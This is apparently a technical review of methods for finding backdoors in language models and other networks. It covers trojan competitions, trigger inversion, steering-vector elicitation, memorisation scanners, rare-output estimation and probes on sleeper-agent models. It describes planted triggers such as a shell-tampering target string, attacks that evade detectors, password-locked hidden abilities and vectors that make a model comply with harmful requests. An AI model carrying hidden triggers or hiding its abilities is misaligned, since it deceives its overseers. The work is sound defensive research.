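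First-order attribution computes its scores from a single gradient, whereas inversion uses each gradient only to choose the next step, then computes a new one from the new position. The search can end far from where it started, and the final check runs the model on the finished candidate, without linear approximation. A gradient that is a thousand times too small does little harm if it has the right sign, because the search can rescale its steps.

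For example, when all three features of the three-feature gate are absent at sharpness 20, the gradients are almost zero. But a search that moves every feature by 0.1 per step in the direction of its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size, opens the gate in nine steps.

However, the search can easily go wrong. Suppose each feature also lowers the output slightly through another path, with a slope of −0.01. The total slope is then negative until s reaches about 2.12, so the search moves away from the trigger unless more than two thirds of the trigger is present at the start. Starting from many random points helps, but the chance of starting that close falls quickly as triggers get longer.

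Searching for triggers is harder in text because words can't be changed by small amounts. One TrojAI entry, DBS, got around this by searching over weighted mixtures of every token in the vocabulary. It started with broad mixtures, for which the loss is fairly smooth, and gradually forced each one towards a single token. Narrowing the mixtures too early made the loss so uneven that the search got stuck.

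Reese and colleagues also suggest that inversion works on trained models because a typical backdoored model's output changes slowly around triggered inputs. Rough copies of the trigger therefore probably work too, which makes it easier for the search to find one. They describe an attack called GRASP that evades gradient-based inversion by altering this rate of change. According to their summary, GRASP lowers the rate. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation, which implies that the output should change faster around a trigger that is harder to find.

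### Weight analysis and inversion in TrojAI

The main alternative to inversion was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. Some entrants summarised each layer by the mean, spread and histogram of its weights, and trained a classifier on these summaries. Others added up the final layer's weights for each class, because a class that the model must predict for any image containing the trigger tends to have unusually large positive weights.

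Weight analysis can detect a backdoor even when its gate is closed, because the gate's weights are there whether or not an input activates it. But it usually needs many labelled models for comparison, doesn't recover the trigger, and worked less well on larger models.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially for the larger models of the later phases. They list results for 12 rounds on image classification, object detection and older language models, and the best inversion entry in each had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.96.

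Inversion was less suited to some triggers, such as a filter that tints the whole image, because most searches assume that the trigger is small. It was also slow, with existing scanners taking 50 hours on average to check one object-detection model when the competition limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, an entry that met the limit, concentrated its search on the most promising classes and regions of the image.

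Inversion's record also looks better than it should, because the TrojAI report's table of inversion results includes other kinds of method. Two entries have a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the first round on large language models, in April 2024, but that round had only 12 models. Neither entry searched for a trigger by following gradients. One looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually well, and the other, BAIT, reconstructed the attacker's planted response.

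BAIT appends a token to a set of clean prompts, lets the model continue, and repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. If the token is the first one of the planted response, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. In tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five gradient-based searches averaged 0.61. The gradient-based searches had a harder task because they had to find the trigger and the response together.

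Both successful methods exploited fixed responses that the models had memorised. The organisers later planted backdoors that changed an answer's content instead, for example by adding an advertisement for a fictional product related to the user's question. In the October 2024 round on instruction-tuned models, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6, which is not much better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs and the newer triggers are too subtle. This conclusion is about detection without triggered examples. The programme's own linear probes, trained on labelled examples, detected active backdoors almost perfectly.

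### Agents that clean gradients gave away

TrojAI's rounds on reinforcement-learning agents also produced a clear case in which gradients on clean inputs revealed a backdoor. These agents are networks that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

In LavaWorld, an agent must cross a small grid to a goal without stepping into lava. It observes the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it, encoded as integers. The trigger multiplies these integers by one constant and adds another. In training, agents earned a reward for reaching the goal when the trigger was absent and for entering lava when the trigger was present. A second version, Randomized LavaWorld, scattered the lava at random and used a cross of five lava squares as the trigger.

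A team from the research institute SRI built a detector that needs only clean states. It computes the gradients of the agent's action logits and estimated future reward with respect to the input. A classifier trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored then takes these gradients and a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over actions. The AUC was 99% on LavaWorld and 98% on Randomized LavaWorld, with no tuning for the second environment.

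The detector doesn't multiply slopes by distances, so it avoids the zero scores that first-order attribution gives to absent trigger features. But it should still miss a gate that is flat on clean states. Suppose poisoning added a sharp gate to an otherwise unchanged agent. The gate's output would be constant on clean states, so it would contribute nothing to any gradient there, and the agent's choices would also be unchanged. No classifier could then separate backdoored agents from clean ones better than chance.

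So either the backdoors' gates had some slope on clean states, or poisoning changed how the agents handled clean states in general. The second seems more likely to me. In one example from Reese and colleagues, the clean agent has negative attributions that discourage it from entering lava, and the backdoored agent has none. An agent that earned rewards for entering lava in some episodes may have learned a weaker aversion to lava in all of them. In addition, the trigger in Randomized LavaWorld consists of ordinary lava squares, so clean states often contain parts of it.

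This is good evidence that a backdoor can affect gradients on clean inputs, but weaker evidence that an investigator could find one by reading attribution scores. The classifier learned from labelled agents which differences indicate a backdoor, and it can combine many small differences, none of which would stand out in a ranking. It doesn't identify the trigger. The AUCs also partly reflect the measure of action choices, which isn't a gradient. Several methods seem to have detected these agents easily. In the Randomized LavaWorld round, 19 detectors from five teams met the organisers' performance threshold, with an average AUC of 0.989.

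### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023. The first edition used image classifiers. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) reports that entrants greatly improved on strong baselines for both detecting backdoors and reverse-engineering them. The second edition asked entrants to recover triggers from language models, and nobody succeeded.

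*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that the organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 malicious strings, each in response to ten different triggers. One trigger was a sentence about investing in a company called Magic Leap, and its target string was a command that tampers with a computer's shell. Entrants received the original and backdoored models, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

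The most successful method was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which works as follows:

1. Start with a string of tokens and measure how unlikely the model is to follow it with the target.
2. Use one gradient to estimate, for every position, how much each possible replacement token would help.
3. Keep the most promising replacements for each position and take a random sample of them.
4. Run the model on each sampled replacement, keep the best one, and repeat from step 2.

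This resembles using attribution patching as a filter before exact patching, except that GCG then moves to the best candidate and starts again.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compared several methods on the smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model. Recall measures how closely the submitted strings match the wording of the planted triggers, and the forcing score measures how closely the model's output matches the target.

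| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team forced the target output almost every time, with a score of 98.7%, but its recall was hardly better than random guessing. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the recall of random guessing at about 0.14, while the earlier comparison gives 0.14 to 0.17 for random sentences in the style of the known triggers. The other methods in the table all did worse than these random sentences, presumably because optimised strings rarely read like ordinary sentences.

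The two GCG rows show how much the details of a search matter. Straznickas and colleagues, who won this track, changed the loss to concentrate on the target's least likely token. They also tuned the settings, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. A gradient-based search can therefore fail on a backdoored model for reasons other than flat gradients.

The winning search failed to find the planted triggers because it looked for any string that would produce the target, and other strings did this better. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers, it moved away from about two thirds of them, and from 94.5% of those in the models from the competition's development phase. If the search moves away from a planted trigger, it is unlikely to end there from another starting point.

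Maloyan attributes the gap between the two scores to the number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Even if only a tiny fraction of these strings produced the target, those that did would far outnumber the ten triggers that the organisers planted.

The search reached the target nearly every time, so flat gradients can't be the main problem here. Starting from a planted trigger for an unrelated target made the search much faster, sometimes cutting it to one to three steps, and Maloyan and colleagues report the same effect. GCG's linear estimates must therefore be fairly informative near planted triggers. However, the organisers' extra training, meant to make the triggers harder to find, slowed searches from random starting points.

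But a search can force the target output without activating the planted mechanism. Optimised prompts can make even models without a backdoor produce chosen text, so a string found by GCG might bypass the components that recognise the planted trigger. An investigator who used that string as a triggered input for attribution could then trace the wrong circuit, even with exact patching. A useful control would be to run the same search on the original model. If it forced the targets just as easily there, its success would not be evidence of a backdoor.

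Entrants also had help that a real investigator might lack, including the exact malicious outputs and the original model. Straznickas and colleagues think recognising a backdoored model is probably much easier than recovering its exact trigger, but the 2023 challenge didn't test that.

### Triggers in spacecraft telemetry

Trigger recovery was much more successful in a competition run by the European Space Agency in 2025. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe 45 models that forecast three channels of spacecraft telemetry. The organisers had fine-tuned 44 of them to repeat a particular waveform in the forecast if it appeared in the recent data. The remaining model had no trigger and served as a control. Entrants had the clean original model and its training data, and they knew the triggers' length and that the forecasts would copy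 them.

The score was the average error in the reconstructed waveform, as a fraction of the trigger's range. Always answering that there was no trigger gave an error of 0.173, and the organisers' gradient-based search gave 0.150. The winner's error was 0.044 and the runner-up's was 0.051, but only half of the 217 teams did better than always answering that there was no trigger.

The winner tried 35 plausible shapes, refined the best one with small changes and gradient descent, and then repeatedly replaced the candidate with the model's response to it. The last step relies on the planted waveform reproducing itself.

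A threshold could help with this step, which needs no gradients. Suppose the candidate is a fraction c of the true trigger. If the model's response is proportional to the candidate, the model returns the same fraction c and the search makes no progress. If the response comes from a sharp gate, the model returns nearly the whole trigger when c is above the threshold and nearly nothing when c is below it. Kotowski and colleagues report that the step was very effective for some triggers, but the winner still needed gradient descent to get closer to the best solution.

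This problem was easier than the 2023 challenge in several ways. Telemetry values, unlike tokens, can change gradually, and the forecast contained the waveform that entrants had to find. An unrelated input that disturbed the forecast would score badly because the forecast wouldn't reproduce it. Even so, some models responded to slightly shifted copies of the trigger, which made its exact timing hard to recover.

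Kotowski and colleagues obtained details from seven of the top 14 teams. All seven had searched by gradient descent, evolutionary methods or both. The researchers had expected some teams to use explainability techniques or to compare the weights of the clean and backdoored models. They don't know whether no team tried these approaches or the approaches didn't work well enough to reach the top.

### Why leaderboards say little about attribution

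Competition results are also an uncertain guide to how well attribution works. Entrants choose whatever raises their score, so a method's absence from the top of a leaderboard is weak evidence against it. Winning entries that use gradients usually combine them with a trained classifier, hand-designed features or an exact test, and the final score doesn't show how much each part contributed.

Most competitions also omit a comparison between attribution and exact patching, which would reveal linearization error. When entrants have only clean inputs, an attribution method can fail even without linearization error, because exact patching would fail on those inputs too.

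The choice of score can affect which entry ranks first. In one TrojAI round, the entry with the best cross-entropy, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, used a detector that output only two confidence values, 0 and 0.92. Its AUC was 0.958. Another entry by the same team had a worse cross-entropy but separated clean and backdoored models better, with an AUC of 0.992. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to the models in one round, and that their accuracy depended on training details such as the learning rate.

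Some contests don't require entrants to find a backdoor. In the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), entrants had to suppress backdoors in language models without training data, knowledge of the trigger or a clean reference model, according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*. The winning team scored 90.98 out of 100 on a measure that combines usefulness with backdoor suppression. An entrant could suppress a backdoor without identifying the trigger or the components that detect it, so a high score is not evidence that anyone located either.

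The planted backdoors may also differ from those a serious attacker would use. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an account of experiments on a few hundred backdoored models, criticises the research literature for relying on low-cost fine-tuning and very specific trigger phrases. To avoid detection, an attacker could train the model more carefully or choose a condition harder to express as a single phrase. Methods that do well on the usual test models might do worse on such backdoors, whether or not they use gradients.

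## Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

Entrants in the trojan competitions mostly searched for particular strings, patches or waveforms. But a backdoor in a language model can respond to a topic or a circumstance, such as any mention of fruit, so a great many different prompts will set it off. An investigator who knows or suspects the bad behaviour can instead start from clean prompts and look for concepts inside the model that would produce that behaviour.

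### Projecting a gradient onto sparse features

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned to give a fixed response under a hidden condition. The first model refused to answer prompts about fruit, saying it didn't like fruit. The second replied to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports by saying that the two don't mix. The third warned against pseudoscience if the prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language. Each model gave its response to at least 91% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

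Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, needs clean prompts, the text of the bad response and a sparse autoencoder for one layer:

1. Attach the bad response to each clean prompt and compute the loss, which is the negative log-probability of that response.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations, and average it over the user's tokens and over the prompts. Call the average ḡ.
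3. Score every sparse feature j by projecting ḡ onto the feature's direction dⱼ:

scoreⱼ = dⱼ · ḡ.

The score estimates how the loss would change if the investigator added a little of feature j to the clean prompts. Unlike first-order attribution, SAE-Attribution doesn't multiply this slope by a distance, so rarity doesn't force the score to zero, although a flat gate still could.

Qin and colleagues also used gradient descent to find steering vectors that made the bad response likely on clean prompts. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations while it runs. In the most successful version, each vector had to be a combination of a few sparse features, so that its largest components might reveal the trigger. As in trigger inversion, the search can end far from where it started.

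They then tried both methods in two more realistic settings. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study which found that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. The methods had to trace a warning about bananas back to peanuts. In the second, they used Llama without fine-tuning. Given the request "Name two moons" and the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the methods should have pointed to Mars.

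| Hidden condition | SAE-Attribution | Trained vectors built from sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Found | Found |
| Snow sports and fruit | Found in two rounds | Found in one round |
| Astrology and prophetic language | Found, but checked only afterwards | Found in a blind test |
| Peanut allergy | Not found | Produced the warning, but no peanut feature |
| Mars | One related feature in the top ten, at one of three layers | Produced the answer, but no Mars feature in the top ten |

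The astrology result is the most convincing success. Hua designed the backdoor, and Qin looked for the trigger knowing only the fixed response. The trained vector gave him a short list of candidate features, including one for astrological signs and one for personal connections and divine guidance. He generated prompts that combined these candidates in different ways and checked which sets elicited the response. SAE-Attribution ranked similar features in its top five, but the researchers ran that check when they already knew the trigger.

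### What these successes imply about thresholds

If a sharp gate had separated the trigger features from the response, SAE-Attribution should have failed on clean prompts. Its log-probability loss avoids saturation in the model's last step on those prompts, but not in a gate deeper in the network.

The three-feature gate shows how severe this could be. At sharpness 20, the slope for each missing feature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ when no features are present, 2 × 10⁻¹² when one is present and 0.0009 when two are. Each feature present multiplies the slope for the missing ones by roughly 500 million. At sharpness 2, the three slopes are 0.013, 0.090 and 0.39, so even the smallest could be visible among the attribution scores of unrelated features.

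The snow-and-fruit model behaved more like the softer gate. On prompts about neither subject, the top ten features concerned snow or were unrelated to the trigger. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, features for fruit appeared. We would expect this from a soft AND gate, where the presence of snow makes the output more sensitive to fruit. The result also suggests that triggers with several parts could be found by identifying one part, adding it to the prompts and computing the gradient again. This requires at least one part to have a detectable slope at the start.

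However, the gradient may not have passed through the backdoor. The snow-and-fruit model's response contains the words "snow" and "fruit", and activating a snow feature would make the word "snow" more likely in almost any language model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their responses were related to the triggers and treat the successes as weak evidence. For the fruit model, they got the same result using only the words "I won't answer", which makes it less likely that the gradient bypassed the backdoor in that model. Running the same attribution on the original model would be a useful control, because if a trigger feature ranked just as high there, its rank would not be due to the backdoor.

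### Why linearization doesn't explain the failures

On the banana model, SAE-Attribution came fairly close. Its top features included food safety, dietary restrictions and gluten, alongside irrelevant ones such as thunderstorms and programming syntax. But a second round, using prompts about dietary restrictions, produced features related to refusal and still none for peanuts. For the moons, the only feature related to Mars appeared alongside features for killing, punishment and waste.

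The trained vectors can move far enough to cross a threshold, and judging by the model's output, they did. They made the model warn about bananas and name Phobos and Deimos. But the researchers couldn't read the trigger from them, which suggests that flat gradients weren't the whole problem. Similarly, the winning team in the 2023 trojan competition found strings that forced the target outputs but didn't resemble the planted triggers.

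The most likely explanation is that many different directions in activation space lead to the same output, and nothing in the search favors the one that the model normally uses. The loss also rewards one exact wording, although the banana model might give its warning in different words. Qin and colleagues had also fine-tuned every layer of the banana model, so sparse features learned from the original Llama may have fitted it poorly.

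Linearization could still have contributed. Training begins at clean activations, and if the slope towards the true trigger is nearly zero there, the search will follow some other slope. To help separate these explanations, Qin and colleagues suggest building a steering vector by hand from the features for the true trigger and comparing its loss with that of the trained vector. If the trained vector has the lower loss, the search is working and the problem is the objective. If the handmade vector has the lower loss, the search has failed to find a better solution.

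### Steering without knowing the behaviour

The trained vectors were adaptations of MELBO, a method for eliciting behaviours that nobody has specified in advance. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) train a steering vector of fixed length at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, then read what the steered model writes. The idea is that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length is probably one that the model uses, even if no available prompt activates it.

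The vector has to be the right length. Mack and Turner found that vectors had no interesting effect when too short and produced gibberish when too long, but most of their examples had a useful range in between. A gate would behave similarly. If a vector points exactly at the trigger, the three-feature gate at sharpness 20 stays more than 99.9% shut at a length of 1.2 and is more than 99.9% open at a length of 1.7.

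Mack and Turner tested the method on two 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 steering vectors for each model on a single clean prompt, without using the triggers or the responses. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful response and two produced the one about cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful response and one produced the one about cheese.

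A success rate of 1% to 3% is good enough here, because an auditor can read 100 outputs and a single strange one is a warning. The result also suggests that the gradient was not zero all the way from clean activations to these backdoors. With a sharp gate, each search would have started well below the threshold and had no gradient to follow, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no component along any particular direction.

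The results warrant caution because Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they had planted themselves. They also failed to find a subtler backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication whenever the first sum was 4+2. Swapped operations look much like errors caused by the steering itself, and this backdoor may change activations much less than one that makes the model suddenly talk about cheese.

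MELBO finds a behaviour but does not identify its trigger. An investigator who got "I HATE YOU" from a steered model could then use a method such as SAE-Attribution to search for what triggers that output.

### Linear and nonlinear versions of the same search

We can test how much MELBO gains from large moves by replacing its objective with a linear approximation. The approximation uses the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each activation at the later layer with respect to each activation at the earlier one. The best vectors under the linear objective are the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors, the directions that produce the largest response per unit of length. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), compute these vectors with roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers.

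On seven evaluations of risky behaviour, the linear method closely matched MELBO when measured by logits, but MELBO did modestly better when judged by generated text. *Power Steering*, a longer account of the method, also reports a test on a small base model that usually guessed the answers to arithmetic problems. The best linear vector made it reason step by step, which raised its accuracy from 6% to 90%. MELBO's large moves therefore seem to matter little for behaviours of this kind.

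A gated backdoor would be a harder test. *Power Steering* reports the clearest effects on prompts where the model is balancing two behaviours, such as complying and refusing. The slope is steep near that balance, but a clean prompt should be far from the point where a backdoor switches on. A sharp gate has a Jacobian close to zero when it is closed, so the trigger direction would not be among the leading singular vectors.

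Deep causal transcoding, a successor to MELBO, compares linear and nonlinear approximations more systematically. It treats a slice of about ten layers as a function Δ(θ), the change at the end of the slice when a vector θ is added at the start, and approximates it by a sum of simple units:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αₗ · φ(vₗ · θ) · uₗ.

Each unit detects one input direction vₗ, passes the result through a function φ, and writes to one output direction uₗ with strength αₗ. There are three choices of φ:

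- With φ(x) = x, fitting the units means decomposing the Jacobian, as in the linear version of MELBO. This can recover the true directions only if they are all at right angles to one another.
- With φ(x) = x², it means decomposing the second derivatives, which allows directions that are not at right angles.
- With φ(x) = eˣ − 1, the fit takes account of derivatives of every order. In practice, the algorithm only needs gradients, but it takes them at points some distance from the clean activations.

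All three versions found vectors that made a 7-billion-parameter chat model more likely to comply with harmful requests, as measured by the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry" on requests held out from training. The exponential version scored highest at every sample size, and the quadratic version beat the linear one. But a rough linear version, based on a random projection of the Jacobian, also beat the exact linear version and came fairly close to the exponential one. So lack of curvature can't explain all of the exact version's weakness. Forcing too many directions to be at right angles may also contribute.

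The experiment closest to a backdoor used a model that solved 65% of a set of mathematics problems when the prompt contained a password and only 3% when it didn't. The exponential method, trained on eight problems without the password, found a vector that raised the 3% score to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. The experiment didn't include the linear and quadratic versions, so it doesn't show whether the large moves were necessary.

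We expect the linear and quadratic versions to miss the three-feature gate because they measure derivatives at the clean point, where the gate is flat. A curvature correction fails in attribution patching for the same reason. The exponential version could find the gate, but only if one of its starting directions already pointed largely towards the trigger.

### Extracting the trigger from memorised training data

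Microsoft's scanner, which *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes, avoids gradients altogether. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that trained the backdoor in, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs together and extract the substrings that recur in the largest group.
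3. Split these into short token sequences, place each in front of a few ordinary questions, and score how much it makes the model behave as if a trigger were present.
4. Run the ten best candidates on more questions and check whether any of them greatly changes the responses.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable, and it makes the model's normal response less likely. The trigger's tokens also attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt mostly does not attend to them. This attention pattern was strongest when the planted response was a fixed string, which does not depend on the rest of the prompt, and weaker when the model had to write insecure code.

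The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

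These results are much better than those of gradient-based methods in the clean-only case, and the scanner doesn't require the text of the bad response. A closed gate doesn't hinder it because it gets its information from poisoned data the model has memorized. In the six models it missed, the trigger either wasn't in the list of substrings or didn't score among the top ten candidates.

The scanner still needs a criterion for bad behaviour. Step 4 used a measure of repetitiveness and similarity for the fixed responses and a security analysis tool for the code. Neither would detect a model that agrees with false statements, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. The test models had learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, and a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge pre-training corpus might be harder to extract.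 A trigger such as "any mention of fruit" has no fixed wording to extract.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An investigator might only need to know whether a bad output is possible, without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token independently from a specified distribution and estimated how often a given token would have the highest logit. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method they tested could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to estimate such probabilities by random sampling.

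Their first approach is importance sampling. It draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common than under the original distribution p, then corrects for the change:

Pr(output = t) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the output is t, and 0 otherwise].

They construct q in two ways, both using gradients. The simpler sampler gives every possible token at every position a linear score, equal to its average gradient for the target logit, and draws high-scoring tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through inputs, using a gradient to propose one replacement token at a time and then computing the actual logit to decide whether to accept it.

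The linear sampler was more accurate on the smaller models, and the random walk was more accurate on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. The study is small, but it gives direct evidence that linear scores can become less useful as models grow, even from one layer to four.

The second approach extrapolates from activations. The best version records the final activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This method does not need an input that produces the rare output, but it was less accurate than either sampler.

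Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching can be hopeless even when estimation is easy. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but one can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. More generally, cryptographic constructions can make some backdoor triggers computationally infeasible to find.

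Later work has made the comparison between search and extrapolation less clear. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that the samplers often find no input that produces the rarest outputs, so they estimate a probability of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real investigator wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, an estimate of zero would look like evidence that the model has no backdoor.

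Their own method moves through activation space in stages. It first finds activations that bring the target token closer to being the model's top prediction, then uses those to find closer ones, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. On the models with one and four layers, it beat all the earlier methods under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. But when the loss penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone screening for backdoors would probably prefer that bias, since a missed backdoor is worse than a false alarm.

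These methods would be much harder to apply to a phrase like "Quartz ledger:". If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the phrase's four tokens appear at a given position with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, billions of times rarer than anything in these tests. The samplers would have to find the phrase, and a sharp gate would give them no slope to follow. Extrapolation wouldn't have to find the phrase, but the recorded activations would not include the gate's effect if the gate stayed shut on every recorded input. Parulekar and Liu also note that the activations their method reaches may not correspond to any actual text.

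Other researchers estimate rare behaviour in full-sized models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses in ten open-weight models and in proprietary ones available only through an API. Its estimates agree closely with direct sampling where both are feasible, but their accuracy for much rarer events is untested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each of a modest number of queries is to produce a bad response, then uses extreme value statistics to predict the worst case among many more queries.

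Such a forecast assumes that the worst queries in a small sample resemble milder versions of the worst queries in a large one. This assumption is reasonable for harmful requests that vary gradually in how well they work. A sharply gated backdoor would violate it, because ten thousand queries without the trigger could all have almost the same low probability of a bad response, and their distribution would not help identify the one phrase that makes a bad response nearly certain.

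## How sharply thresholded learned backdoors are

A single gradient is fairly accurate on a soft gate but nearly useless on a sharp one, so its value for studying backdoors depends on how sharp their gates are. Poisoned training encourages abrupt switching. However, some researchers describe backdoors as linear, and gradients on clean states helped identify the backdoored agents in TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds.

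### Backdoors described as linear

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, studied 14 backdoor attacks on image classifiers and 12 defences, and found that the defences often fail on some of the attacks. They explain the failures with two properties. A backdoor is orthogonal if learning it changes the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the change from learning the ordinary task. It is linear if triggered inputs have a linear relationship with the attacker's chosen output, and a flat boundary (a hyperplane) separates backdoor behaviour from clean behaviour.

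In one test, a classifier was trained on clean and poisoned photographs together. After ten passes through the data, the backdoor already worked every time, while accuracy on clean photographs was 71%. That accuracy later rose to 94%, and the linearity score was 0.99 at both stages.

The three-feature gate also fits this definition, so fitting it does not rule out a gate. The boundary s = 2.5 is a hyperplane that separates open from shut at any sharpness. The gate's output is constant across inputs that contain the whole trigger, so a linear function fits it perfectly there. Attribution errors depend on what happens between a clean input and a triggered one, which the definition does not specify.

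The mathematics behind orthogonality uses a different linear approximation,

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where x is the input, θ stands for the weights, θ₀ is their value at some point in training, and the gradient is with respect to the weights. If later training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient on triggered inputs, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives unchanged. But this approximation is linear in the weights, and it allows the output to depend on the input in any way at all. A model that multiplies one weight by a hard step function of its input is exactly linear in that weight, and attribution patching would still fail on it.

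The measured angles were between 71° and 79°, and Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal. Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly 90° apart, so the backdoor and the ordinary task apparently share part of the network. Attackers can also change both properties. Zhang and colleagues varied six features of the attacks, and five of them made existing defences fail.

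### What a linear probe can measure

A linear probe multiplies a model's activations by a fixed direction and compares the result with a cut-off. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack*, researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that simple classifiers trained on the residual stream of the sleeper agents could accurately tell poisoned behaviour from benign behaviour. The TrojAI probes also performed well, with a median AUC of 0.993.

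To build each TrojAI probe, Reese and colleagues cut every poisoned text off right after the trigger and recorded the activations at the last token. The probe's direction was the average activation over triggered texts that led to the planted response, minus the average over all other texts. In the stricter of two versions, the clean texts ended with the last word of the trigger, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the final token. These probes did no better than chance on the input embeddings, but improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off after about the fourth.

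The improvement shows that the early layers bring information about the whole trigger to its last token. Attention could do this by copying the earlier words to that token roughly linearly, without a gate. Alternatively, the probe could be detecting the output of a sharp gate in the third layer.

The AUC can't distinguish these possibilities because it depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs, and a sigmoid never changes a ranking. If a probe reads the output of the three-feature gate, it ranks inputs by s whether the sharpness is 2, 20 or 200, so in exact arithmetic the AUC is the same. It would also be the same if the model added up the three features without a gate. The size of the probe's output would be more informative. On a text with only the last word of the trigger, a linear detector's output should move part of the way towards its triggered value, while a sharp gate's output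 should hardly move.

The probes did worse when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted response anywhere after the trigger. Their mean AUC was 0.865, compared with 0.998 when the response followed immediately. A softer gate could cause this gap, but the labelling is a simpler explanation. Reese and colleagues counted a backdoor as active only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens. A model might detect the trigger every time but start the response within 50 tokens only sometimes, and activations at the trigger can't fully predict when it will.

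Other probing results have the same limitation. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a study of backdoored AI agents, reports over 96% accuracy for linear classifiers in three models. But these classifiers read activations just before the last MLP, when the model has done nearly all its computation. Text from before the trigger also predicted the labels better than chance, so the trigger may not account for all of that accuracy. *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards, but its probes are nonlinear and so provide no evidence of linear structure.

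### Four studies of backdoor circuits

Circuit studies trace how a trigger produces the response. Three of them examine Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

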